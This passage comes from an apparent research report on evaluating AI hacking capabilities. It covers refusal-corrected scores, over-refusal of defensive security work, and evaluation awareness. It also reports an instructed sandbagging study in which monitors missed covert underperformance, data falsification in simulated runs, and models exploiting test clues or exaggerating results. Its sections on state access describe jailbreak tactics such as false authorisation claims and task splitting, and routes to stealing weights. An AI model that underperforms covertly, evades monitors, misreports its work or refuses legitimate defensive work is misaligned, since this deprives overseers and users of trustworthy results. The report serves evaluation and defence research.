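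Astra scored 39.0% on the newer flaws, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post. The drop from 100% is consistent with contamination having inflated the original result, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so the drop doesn't show how much of the perfect score came from memory. The post also reports a score of 42.4% on ExploitGym, which it describes as the hardest of the three tests.

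OpenAI notes that Astra's benchmark results reflect "Daybreak Blue access". Daybreak is its trusted-access programme for defenders, so these scores come from a version with fewer restrictions than the public one, not from a helpful-only model. Any remaining restrictions could not have lowered the perfect score, but they might have lowered the 39.0% score. The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the publicly released model to code review and patching.

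The rest of the evidence came from tests led by human experts on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra found previously unknown flaws and linked them into a complete attack. When the browser opened a prepared web page, the attack escaped the sandbox, the barrier that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

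These tests bear directly on the threshold because they used hardened targets and flaws that nobody had reported. But OpenAI published few details about them. It does not name the products or say how many attempts it made, how much the experts helped, or whether Astra again ran with Daybreak Blue access. Its framework refers to exploits for "many" systems "without human intervention", while the announcement describes one browser and one operating system. OpenAI's summary of the finding, that Astra can work without a person guiding each step, is also slightly weaker than the threshold because it leaves room for some guidance.

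OpenAI based its decision on the whole investigation and had good reason to err on the side of caution. The later AISI result also supports the decision, on different grounds. AISI considers that Zero Energy showed both Astra models devising and carrying out a new attack on a hardened target when given a high-level goal, which is enough to meet the threshold even if the evidence on zero-days is thin. OpenAI's safety documentation for the GPT-6.2 models, published on 17 November, also rates them as Critical.

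OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much the choice of model version can affect test results. For its most demanding biology tests, OpenAI used a helpful-only version, because it had trained the ordinary model to refuse many such requests. For others, it used the ordinary model and corrected for refusals. On one set of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning sign. Astra's real ability lies between the two figures.

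The same distortion could affect hacking tests, and it could grow as developers strengthen refusal training. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick models into helping with prohibited hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If testers leave that training in place, a newer model could score lower than an older one despite being better at hacking.

### Outside tests on real software

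Irregular, a company that tests models' offensive security skills, evaluated GPT-6 Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. Its FrontierCyber benchmark uses current commercial software and hardware instead of a simulated network. Irregular gives the model a verifiable goal but plants no flaw for it to find. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

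| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so Irregular's predictions are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. The improvement is clear at every level except the highest.

Astra found several zero-days during these tests. One, in a widely used open-source database, let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another let a phone app with permission to read text messages change or delete them. A third let an attacker run code through a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had turned off the browser's content sandbox, so a real attacker would need a second flaw to escape that sandbox.

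On a separate benchmark of long, multi-stage operations, Astra averaged a 59% success rate, compared with 27% for Sol. Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Irregular does not say which safeguards were off in any of this work.

Irregular judged that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. That seems to conflict with OpenAI's account of a complete attack on a hardened browser. The most likely explanation is that the tests differed, since "hardened" has no standard definition and OpenAI's experts may have given the model more time, better tools or more direction than Irregular did. The disagreement suggests that success against the best-protected targets still depends heavily on the conditions.

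### What the ranges leave out

Zero Energy had automatic endpoint protection but no security team, human or AI, to investigate what it found or shut the intruder out. A typical successful run lasted 15 hours, so a real team would have had time to react if it had noticed anything. AISI therefore draws no conclusion about whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do damage on a live network.

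In its account of The Last Ones, AISI adds that a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alert. It can therefore scan every machine and try every password without losing points, and it gains none for working quietly. The model might do worse if it had to avoid detection, or it might adapt well once told to, but the range results cannot show which.

Irregular's results suggest that Astra is better than Sol at breaking into systems but not noticeably better at staying hidden. On a set of short, self-contained tasks, Astra scored 100% in both network attacks and finding and exploiting flaws, up from Sol's 94% and 85%. In evasion, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. These figures are rough because the set had only 22 tasks across all three skills.

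An active defence may also make a large difference. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attackers succeeded between 0% and 55% of the time once the company's automated defender could close network ports and change rules during the attack. The company develops such tools, so it has an interest in the result, and the wide range shows that success depends heavily on the particular network.

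Some of the features missing from the ranges would help an attacker. Zero Energy has no cloud services, no staff and none of the forgotten old systems that most companies accumulate. A larger network takes longer to search, but it also offers more ways in. An attacker on a real network can trick an employee, find an exposed password or use a server that nobody has updated for years. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

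Deliberate attacks follow a similar pattern. The NCSC reported in November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency found that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that attackers were combining hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access. These attackers did not need a model that could solve Zero Energy, and a model that failed on a hardened range could still do a lot of harm to organisations that neglect basic security.

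Being noticed by defenders is a much bigger problem for some attackers than for others. A spy who wants to read a ministry's email for a year has to stay hidden throughout, and the ranges provide almost no evidence about that. A ransomware gang needs to stay hidden only until it has stolen or encrypted the data. It can also attack many companies at once and profit from those that respond too slowly. The range results are therefore probably a better guide to quick attacks on poorly monitored networks than to long-term espionage, whether or not a state is behind the attack.

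The attacker may also steer the model. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker, but it expects that a person steering them could improve the results. An experienced operator could recognise when an action was likely to raise an alarm, tell the model to slow down, or call off an attack before the defenders learned much from it.

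## Does removing refusals reveal everything a model can do?

Removing refusals eliminates a large source of error, but it does not reveal everything a model can do. A model that refuses part of a task scores below its ability, sometimes far below. But a version that never refuses has usually had different final training from the released model, which can make it better or worse at hacking for reasons unrelated to refusal. Either version may also detect that it is being tested, or underperform without refusing anything.

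### How refusals lower a score

Models refuse a good deal of cyber work even when it is purely defensive. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of requests overall: 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. These figures include vague answers that avoided usable detail, which is appropriate here because such answers would also earn no points in a hacking test.

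Models most often refused requests for system hardening (closing weaknesses in a machine's set-up), at 43.8%, and malware analysis, at 34.3%, but refused none for log analysis. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. They also refused 21.8% of requests in which students stated that they had permission, compared with 11.6% of requests without that claim, perhaps because people trying to trick a model often make the same claim. When the researchers reworded those requests to leave the claim out, the rate fell to 13.7%. An evaluator who tells the model that the work is authorised might therefore lower its score, at least with models of that generation.

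The exact rates are out of date, but the problem persists. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models.

Each conversation in the competition data was a single exchange, whereas a long attack gives a model many more chances to refuse. If a model refused 12.2% of steps at random, it would get through ten steps without a refusal only about 27% of the time (0.878^10). This is an illustration, not an estimate, because real refusals are not random and a model that accepts a task at the start may well continue. However, an agent working alone often cannot rephrase a refused request as a person can.

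The refusal rate also depends heavily on what the target looks like. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, built simple web pages with known flaws and asked eight models to attack them. In some tests the address was "localhost", which normally means the user's own computer. In others, the same pages appeared at the addresses of real public websites, where Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex refused every time, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 13%.

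The researchers multiplied each model's success rate on localhost by the share of tasks it did not refuse at the public addresses. The result was 74% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13% for Opus 4.5. Dividing each result by the share of tasks not refused gives localhost success rates of about 85% and 87%, so the two models were about equally skilled at these tasks, even though the combined figures make Gemini look far more capable.

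The results were very different in more realistic settings. When Jones and colleagues used a proxy to insert detailed, flawed pages into real websites, six of the eight models refused 5% of the time or less, and Sonnet 4.5 never refused. A model's refusal rate in one test may therefore not carry over to another. A simulated company network on private addresses probably looks more like localhost than like a public website. This may be one reason refusal training seems to have interfered so little with Anthropic's cyber tests of Mythos 5.

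### Correcting the score

Testers who cannot remove refusals can sometimes correct for them. Suppose a model solves a share S of the tasks and refuses a share R. Its success rate without refusals would be between S, if it failed every task it had refused, and S + R, if it solved them all. If the refused tasks were as hard as the rest, the best estimate is S / (1 − R).

OpenAI publishes the upper figure for some of its biology tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves out refused questions, which amounts to the middle estimate. On 60 laboratory questions, correcting Astra's score by counting refusals as right answers raised it from 63% to 90%. Those percentages correspond to 38 right answers and 16 refusals, so leaving out the refusals gives 38 out of 44, or 86%. On three other biology tests, Astra's corrected scores were about 4, 7 and 15 points higher than its raw scores.

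The upper figure can also mislead, because it counts every refusal as a success and Astra refused noticeably more than earlier models on some of these tests. OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some reported scores mostly to its safety training, not to a change in capability. A series of corrected scores could therefore suggest rapid progress when the models were mainly refusing more often.

This arithmetic works for separate questions but not for a long attack. If a model refuses at step 5 of 32, testers don't learn how it would have handled the other 27. Counting the attempt as a success would make no sense, and discarding it might remove the runs in which the model was doing something dangerous. For cyber ranges, testers need a version that doesn't refuse.

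### Paired scores from OpenAI's system cards

The simplest way to check such a version would be to run it and the released model on the same hacking tasks. OpenAI had both kinds of model in late 2024 and early 2025 but did not publish the comparison in the hacking sections of its system cards for o1 and o3-mini. The *o1 system card* (2024) reports that the post-mitigation model solved 46% of high-school capture-the-flag tasks, 13% of collegiate ones and 13% of professional ones, with 12 attempts at each. The *o3-mini system card* gives 61%, 21% and 21%, also only for the post-mitigation model.

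This fits poorly with OpenAI's stated aim at the time of testing the "worst known case" for risk before mitigation. OpenAI rated both models Low for cybersecurity, and it may have seen too few refusals on these puzzles to justify testing a second version. But without the paired results, readers cannot tell how much the refusal training lowered the models' scores.

The o1 system card contains a hint of other effects of final training. The earlier o1-preview solved 25% of the collegiate hacking tasks, almost twice o1's share. OpenAI attributed o1's lower score largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions. If that is right, most of the gap had nothing to do with refusals.

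OpenAI did publish pairs for biology, in these two cards and again for Astra. These pairs are only indirect evidence about hacking, but several of the tasks, like hacking, required a model to use tools and work through a problem.

| Model and task | Version trained to refuse | Version without refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, finding a published virus genome online | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, placing a DNA order through a web browser | 0% | 92% |
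| o3-mini, spotting errors in laboratory protocols | 23% | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra, predicting the effect of changes to a protein | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| GPT-6 Astra, predicting which viruses can enter which cells | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra, predicting how a bacterial virus evolves (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 |

In the DNA order, refusals seem to have hidden what the model could do, although OpenAI does not explain the gap. Refusals cannot explain the genome search, because the version trained to refuse was the one that succeeded. The pre-mitigation version of o1-preview may have had less training in using tools. A tester with only that version would have concluded that the model could not do a search that the released version did reliably.

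The other differences are small. On the laboratory protocols, a 5-point difference across 108 questions is about what chance alone could produce. Astra's helpful-only version did slightly better on two tests and slightly worse on one, and both versions scored zero on a fourth, so there is no sign that the helpful-only version is consistently weaker. Because of the uncertainty, OpenAI ran both versions on the protein test and reported the higher score.

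### GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6-Cyber, a hacking model that OpenAI released in August 2026, allows a more direct comparison. OpenAI built it on GPT-5.6 Sol and trained it to refuse less and to do better at certain specialised tasks, such as finding zero-days. Vetted users can access it through Daybreak Red, the less restricted of Daybreak's two tiers. The other tier, Daybreak Blue, offers Sol without its system-level safeguards.

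OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model responds to requests for advanced attack work, such as bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, normal safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

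Switching off Sol's system-level safeguards made almost no difference here. Nearly all of the remaining resistance to requests like these came from refusal training. A model in a test described as "safeguards off" could therefore still refuse 98% of openly offensive requests.

Yet the same version of Sol got the best result on ExploitBench, the V8 test, so it evidently did not refuse much of that work. The likely reason is again how the task looks. One of OpenAI's sample requests is for a complete tool to get round a Mac's password prompts and decrypt the browser's cookies, with no hint of a legitimate purpose. ExploitBench supplies a published flaw, its patch and debugging tools, and looks like security research. Refusal training can therefore barely change a benchmark score while blocking a request that a criminal might type.

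The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* interpreted the higher completion rate as a change in compliance rather than raw intelligence. That is fair for the completion rates, which measure willingness, but not for the release as a whole, because OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be more skilled. Comparing the two models therefore cannot isolate the effect of removing refusals.

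Even so, the results are mixed. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, and on an internal test of finding new flaws and judging their severity. It did worse than Sol on a test of vulnerability discovery and report writing. OpenAI thinks this was because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports, so it may have lost points more for presentation than for missing flaws.

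GPT-5.6-Cyber also trailed Sol on ExploitBench at the standard limit of 300 turns. Sol used fewer tokens on these tasks, while GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason at greater length. The gap narrowed when OpenAI doubled the limit to 600 turns, which suggests the limit caused part of the shortfall. On both tests, a developer that tested only its more permissive model would have underestimated what ordinary Sol could already do.

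Permissive versions do not always perform worse. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* reports higher scores for GPT-5.5-Cyber than for plain GPT-5.5 on all three benchmarks it lists, including 39.5% against 25.95% on ExploitGym. The effect seems to depend on what else the developer trains the model to do and on what the test rewards.

Refusal rates also change during the training of a single model. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this for Beam, an open-weight model from the company Reflection. In a general test of harmful and harmless requests, one training stage increased refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms, but reduced compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. The next stage reversed about half of the increase in refusals and most of the drop in compliance. Two checkpoints of the same model could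 therefore score differently on a test that provokes refusals. Refusals can also depend on the user. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from people it has flagged as high-risk.

### Gaps left by filtered training data

Removing refusals does not give a model knowledge that it never acquired. If a developer filters hacking material out of the training data, a helpful-only version will have the same gap as the released one. Its score would be a fair estimate of what someone could do by bypassing the released model's refusals, but too low for an attacker who has the weights and can train the model on the missing material.

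So far, training-data filtering seems to be a minor problem in cybersecurity. The Reflection Team removed duplicates, sexual content and unnecessary personal data from Beam's training data, but postponed filtering for particular harms until future models. In its o1 card, OpenAI mentions filtering out sensitive material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but does not mention hacking. As with gpt-oss, developers have aimed their filters mainly at weapons knowledge. An agent with web access can also look up much of what it lacks.

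### Suspicion of a test

Models increasingly recognise evaluations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's written reasoning referred to an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Astra's rate was 50.6% at the maximum setting. The rate is lower when the work looks real. In a simulation built from OpenAI employees' past coding tasks, Astra showed awareness of being evaluated 9.6% of the time, and Sol 2.8%.

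Neither of these tests measured hacking skill, and suspicion could raise or lower a hacking score. A model that takes the target for a practice machine may be more willing to attack it, so a version with its refusal training intact could do more on a cyber range than it would against a real company. A model that suspects a trick may give up early, which would look the same in the results as a lack of skill. In a test built from some of the hardest ExploitGym problems, OpenAI found that much of Astra's reasoning about the evaluation concerned whether the task was intentionally impossible.

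A model can also use clues that a real target would not provide. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to judge five candidate proteins without being told how many were correct. Some unfinished versions of Astra inferred that only one was correct because the name of a setting in the test environment contained "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test. Removing refusals does not prevent this, and a cyber range contains many more files and settings where its designers could leave such a clue.

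OpenAI suggests that evaluators can treat results affected by this kind of reasoning much like results from a test whose answers were in the training data. That is sensible, but it relies on the model writing down its suspicion.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model is sandbagging when it does badly on purpose. It accepts the task, so neither removing refusals nor counting them will expose the sandbagging.

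OpenAI checked whether Astra could sandbag without detection by instructing it to do so. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the instruction reduced accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitoring model then read Astra's reasoning for signs of sandbagging on questions that Astra had answered correctly under normal conditions. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of these cases, compared with nearly all of them for Sol. On an internal software-engineering test, the same kind of monitor caught none of Astra's sandbagging, and OpenAI's production monitor, which can see actions as well as reasoning, caught 2.1%. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

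OpenAI told Astra to underperform, so these results do not show that Astra would do so unprompted. Some evidence suggests it rarely would. AISI found no cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety research without being prompted to. In a simulated research task run by Apollo, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo had only three days to test and saw high rates of test awareness, so it does not regard the low rates as strong evidence about Astra's intentions. None of these studies tested for sandbagging in hacking tasks.

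Anthropic's transcript check for Mythos 5 covered hacking tasks and found no sign that the model held back on them. Such checks are useful as long as a model's reasoning reflects what it is doing. The Astra results suggest that evaluators will be less able to rely on them. Evaluators can also train the model on similar tasks and reward success, which should make it harder for the model to keep underperforming.

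Sandbagging can hide an ability but cannot produce a working exploit, so it does not cast doubt on GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes on Zero Energy. It could explain a failure, which matters especially when a developer cites that failure as evidence that a model is safe to release.

### When the score is a fair measure

A success is good evidence of ability when the flaw was new to the model and the test confirms how the attack worked. Without that confirmation, the score can be too high. In one ExploitBench task, OpenAI gave Astra the description and patch for a V8 flaw, and Astra failed to exploit it. Astra then remembered a different published flaw and used that to run its own code. ExploitBench gives full credit for running code, whichever flaw the model used. The attack would work on a real computer with equally old software, but it is little evidence that Astra can exploit a flaw it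 has never seen. ExploitGym avoids this problem by having a second model check that the attack used the intended flaw.

Failures are harder to interpret, because time limits can hide an ability just as refusals do. The Astra system card describes the expert-led browser test in more detail than OpenAI's announcement of the Critical finding did. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not offer ideas. Astra, working with up to 64 subordinate agents, took 29 hours to produce its first successful attack, on a build that lacked some of the public release's protections. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. If the test had stopped after a day, the result would have been a failure, even with every refusal removed.

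A test score from a model with refusals removed is more likely to understate than overstate what its weights can do, provided the testers have ruled out memorised answers and accidental clues. The score is most dependable when testers report how many runs ended in a refusal, give the model enough time, and test both the released model and a more permissive version. Taking the higher of the two scores on each task makes sense because the aim is to learn what the model can do under any training its developer has already given it. This slightly overstates ability when the scores are noisy, but repeated runs can reduce that error. Repeated runs do not help if both versions have the same gap in their training or if both perform below their ability.

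## How could a state obtain an unrestricted frontier model?

A state has five main ways to get a powerful AI model for hacking. It can steal the weights, misuse the public product, get into a programme for vetted users, build or adapt its own model, or receive access lawfully from the developer. These routes give very different levels of access. A thief who copies the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing, while a spy with an ordinary account still faces the refusals and classifiers that testers try to remove.

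Developers have caught state-backed hackers using ordinary accounts. Nobody has publicly shown that a state has stolen the weights of a leading closed model.

### Stealing the weights

A state that stole a model's weights would have a copy that the developer could not monitor, restrict or withdraw. The copy would still have its refusal training, so at first it would resemble a safeguards-disabled configuration. The state could then remove the refusals through further training, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss, and get a model very close to helpful-only. If the state found a helpful-only version on the developer's servers, it could skip that step.

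Running a stolen model costs far less than training one. RAND's 2024 report on weight security cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens. The thief would still need suitable hardware, because frontier weights take up terabytes. Just loading a two-terabyte model would require at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which an intelligence service could obtain but most amateurs could not.

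The size of the weights also gives the developer some protection. Copying out two terabytes would take about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, but about six months if special hardware capped outgoing traffic at one megabit per second. RAND recommends such caps for developers that expect attacks by states, though some of its experts thought the caps would barely affect legitimate use and others thought they would be both harmful and ineffective.

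RAND lists 38 ways to obtain a model's weights, and many involve little or no hacking. A state can bribe or blackmail an employee, get its own candidate hired, or tamper with equipment before the developer buys it. RAND's experts considered eight of the methods probably out of reach for criminal groups but feasible for states. Strong protection against one method does not make up for weakness against another, and an attacker who finds a single forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine can bypass the developer's other protections.

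RAND also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to match its five attacker categories. The top three are the most relevant here:

| Security level | What it should withstand | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups (OC4) | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 8 |

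In 2024, RAND judged that no developer could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Part of the difficulty is that the copies of the weights that serve customers have to run on machines that answer requests from the internet. At SL5, a developer would keep all other copies on a network with no outside connection, but RAND said that protecting the copies that serve customers to the same standard needed more research.

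These judgements summarise the opinions of 32 experts, who disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Some believed SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The experts agreed much more about criminals and amateurs, and generally saw insiders as a significant risk.

#### How secure are the developers?

Outside estimates put the leading developers well below SL5. In a talk titled *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few starting on SL4. She added that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, places the industry at roughly SL3, which is not designed to stop states. Neither estimate rests on a published audit. IFP, an American think tank, has proposed a national programme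 to reach SL5, covering hardware, software, staff and buildings, so its supporters evidently think that level has not yet been reached.

Anthropic has been unusually open about which attackers its security did not cover. In 2024, it published plans to give staff only temporary access to weights, with a colleague's approval and a hardware key, and to plant fake weights as bait for intruders. But in May 2025 it narrowed its ASL-3 Security Standard, which already excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Among insiders, the standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, so the standard was no longer meant to stop an ordinary employee blackmailed by a foreign government. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, so this wording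 describes its aims in 2025 and not necessarily its security now.

OpenAI tightened its security in August 2026, when it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it promised stronger protection and encryption for the weights, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. According to the Astra system card, OpenAI now encrypts the model's checkpoints, limits who can reach them, restricts outgoing traffic and checks specifically for attempts to remove weights. It also has a programme to detect insiders who might help an attacker.

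A thief cannot use encrypted weights without the key, but the developer normally has to decrypt them to run the model. An attacker who controls the right machine at that point may be able to copy them. Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect data during processing. RAND's experts saw it as the most promising answer, but said in mid-2024 that it was not ready for this use. OpenAI's account of its controls does not mention confidential computing or specify which attackers the controls should stop. Encryption also cannot protect a copy taken before OpenAI introduced it.

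#### What is publicly known about theft?

RAND counted one clear leak of a leading model, and arguably a second. Meta's first Llama model leaked online in 2023, and in January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that performed close to GPT-4. Both companies had already shared the weights with outsiders, and neither leak has a known link to a state. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also describes a 2023 break-in at OpenAI. The hacker reached the company's internal messages and took private information about its technology, but is not known to have taken any weights.

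The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. RAND notes that most advanced, persistent intruders stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public. A state that had stolen a model would also have good reason to use it quietly, because a developer that learned of the theft could change its security and warn likely targets.

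### Misusing the public service

A state that signs up for an ordinary account gets much less access than one that steals the weights. It can send requests to the model, but the refusal training, classifiers and monitoring all remain in place. The developer can also read the conversations and close the account, which can stop an attack partway through if it depends on the model.

State hackers have used public models by getting around their safeguards. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes the best-documented case. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming tool, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group told Claude that it worked for a legitimate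 security company and was testing defences, and it split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic did not say how many, but even five would be only about 17% of the targets. Claude also made the operators' work harder by exaggerating its results. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery.

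This case shows that a state can get real help from a product with its safeguards on, at least if those safeguards are weak, but not that the group had anything like a helpful-only model. The group had to disguise its aims and check for false results, and it lost its accounts when Anthropic discovered the campaign.

A state could also exploit the way models judge a target by its address. Jones and colleagues point out that a user can make a remote system, such as a hospital's website, appear at an address on the user's own computer. They suggest that models should examine the target before deciding whether to help, but very few of the agents they tested examined the target and then refused.

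State-linked users also tried to disguise their purpose in later cases. Google's threat analysts reported in February 2026 that APT31, a Chinese state-backed group, had asked Gemini to act as a security expert, analyse vulnerabilities and plan tests against specific American targets. The same month, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but the user later returned with reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. That case involved propaganda, not hacking, but it illustrates that a refusal achieves little when the user has other tools.

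Developers have made jailbreaking harder since 2025. While testing Astra's safeguards, OpenAI found that known jailbreaks did not lead to successful exploits on ExploitBench. Its automated searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits, and OpenAI then took steps to block them. Four outside companies also looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

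One part of OpenAI's search used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, an older AI chip. At an assumed $1 to $2 per hour, that would cost $200,000 to $400,000, well within the $10 million budget that RAND assigns to an OC4 operation. A state could therefore afford a similar search, but it would find the work harder because OpenAI's testers could read the model's private reasoning and its safeguards' internal rules. A state would also risk losing accounts whenever its attempts attracted attention.

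Spreading the work over many accounts would reduce that risk. OpenAI's threat model includes users who combine permitted steps across sessions, accounts and products into an attack. A state has the staff and false identities to do this for a long time. But each request still passes through a foreign company's computers and may reveal a target or a technique. An intelligence service might accept that exposure for routine work such as writing phishing emails, but not for an operation that depends on a secret zero-day.

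### Entering a vetted-user programme

A trusted-access version is more useful to a hacker than an ordinary account. The Astra system card compares how often the model completed different kinds of security work with standard access and with Daybreak Blue:

| Type of work | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a small exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks to test defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |
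| Finding, analysing and patching flaws | Lower | 100% |

Daybreak Blue still blocks many requests. With this access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the openly offensive requests in a test that OpenAI also used for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Monitoring also continues. A state inside the programme would therefore have a good assistant for finding flaws and proving that attackers could exploit them, but would need other tools for some of the remaining work. It might get further through Daybreak Red, where GPT-5.6-Cyber completes nearly all openly offensive requests.

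A state could gain access by setting up a fake security company, taking over a real member's account, or recruiting someone who already has access. OpenAI's threat model includes trusted identities that an attacker has compromised. Individual members must turn on extra account security before they can use Daybreak Blue, and OpenAI says it is restricting access for high-risk organisations and countries. These steps make it harder to steal an account or apply openly from a rival state, but they do less to stop a real employee of an approved company who is secretly working for a foreign government.

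Outsiders can quickly get around a restricted release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that in April 2026, members of a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced that only selected companies would receive it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that did evaluation work for Anthropic. Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

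The group reportedly kept using the model, although not for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems and had seen no sign that the activity had spread to its own systems. Fortune (2026) described the intruders as a handful of members of a private Discord group. Nothing in these reports suggests a state was involved, but if a few Discord users could get access on the first day, a state willing to recruit or bribe a contractor probably could too.

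The incident also points to a weakness in testing, because outside evaluators often need model versions that developers withhold from everyone else. SecureBio, for example, received a version of Astra that did not refuse biology requests. Someone who broke into a testing company might therefore reach an actual helpful-only model, although usually through the developer's servers and only for as long as the access lasts. OpenAI appears to recognise this danger, since it promised in August to give its testing partners recommended security controls for higher-risk work.

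More users also mean more people for a state to approach. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* reported that around 40 organisations had Mythos Preview, including the 12 members of Project Glasswing. Each could have many employees with access, and their contractors add more. OpenAI began more narrowly, giving a small group of testers Astra's advanced hacking abilities before expanding access through Daybreak Blue.

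An insider at the developer could provide much more than one at a customer. A researcher with the right permissions might run a helpful-only version, describe how it works, or help outsiders steal the weights, which would give the state a permanent copy. No state is publicly known to have obtained a restricted frontier model through an insider, but such a case would be especially hard to detect because spying can look the same as an insider's ordinary work.

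### Building or adapting its own model

A state can avoid American developers altogether by using a domestic model or downloading an open-weight one. It would then hold the weights and could remove refusals, train the model on its own hacking data and keep every operation secret. This would give it as much control as stealing a model. But the model may be less capable than the ones in the headline tests, since the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months.

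State hackers have already used open-weight models. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and ran the commands it received. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group connected with Russian military intelligence. The hackers used a public hosting service, so they did not have to run the model themselves. They used the model to list files and system information, a much easier task than the attacks in AISI's ranges.

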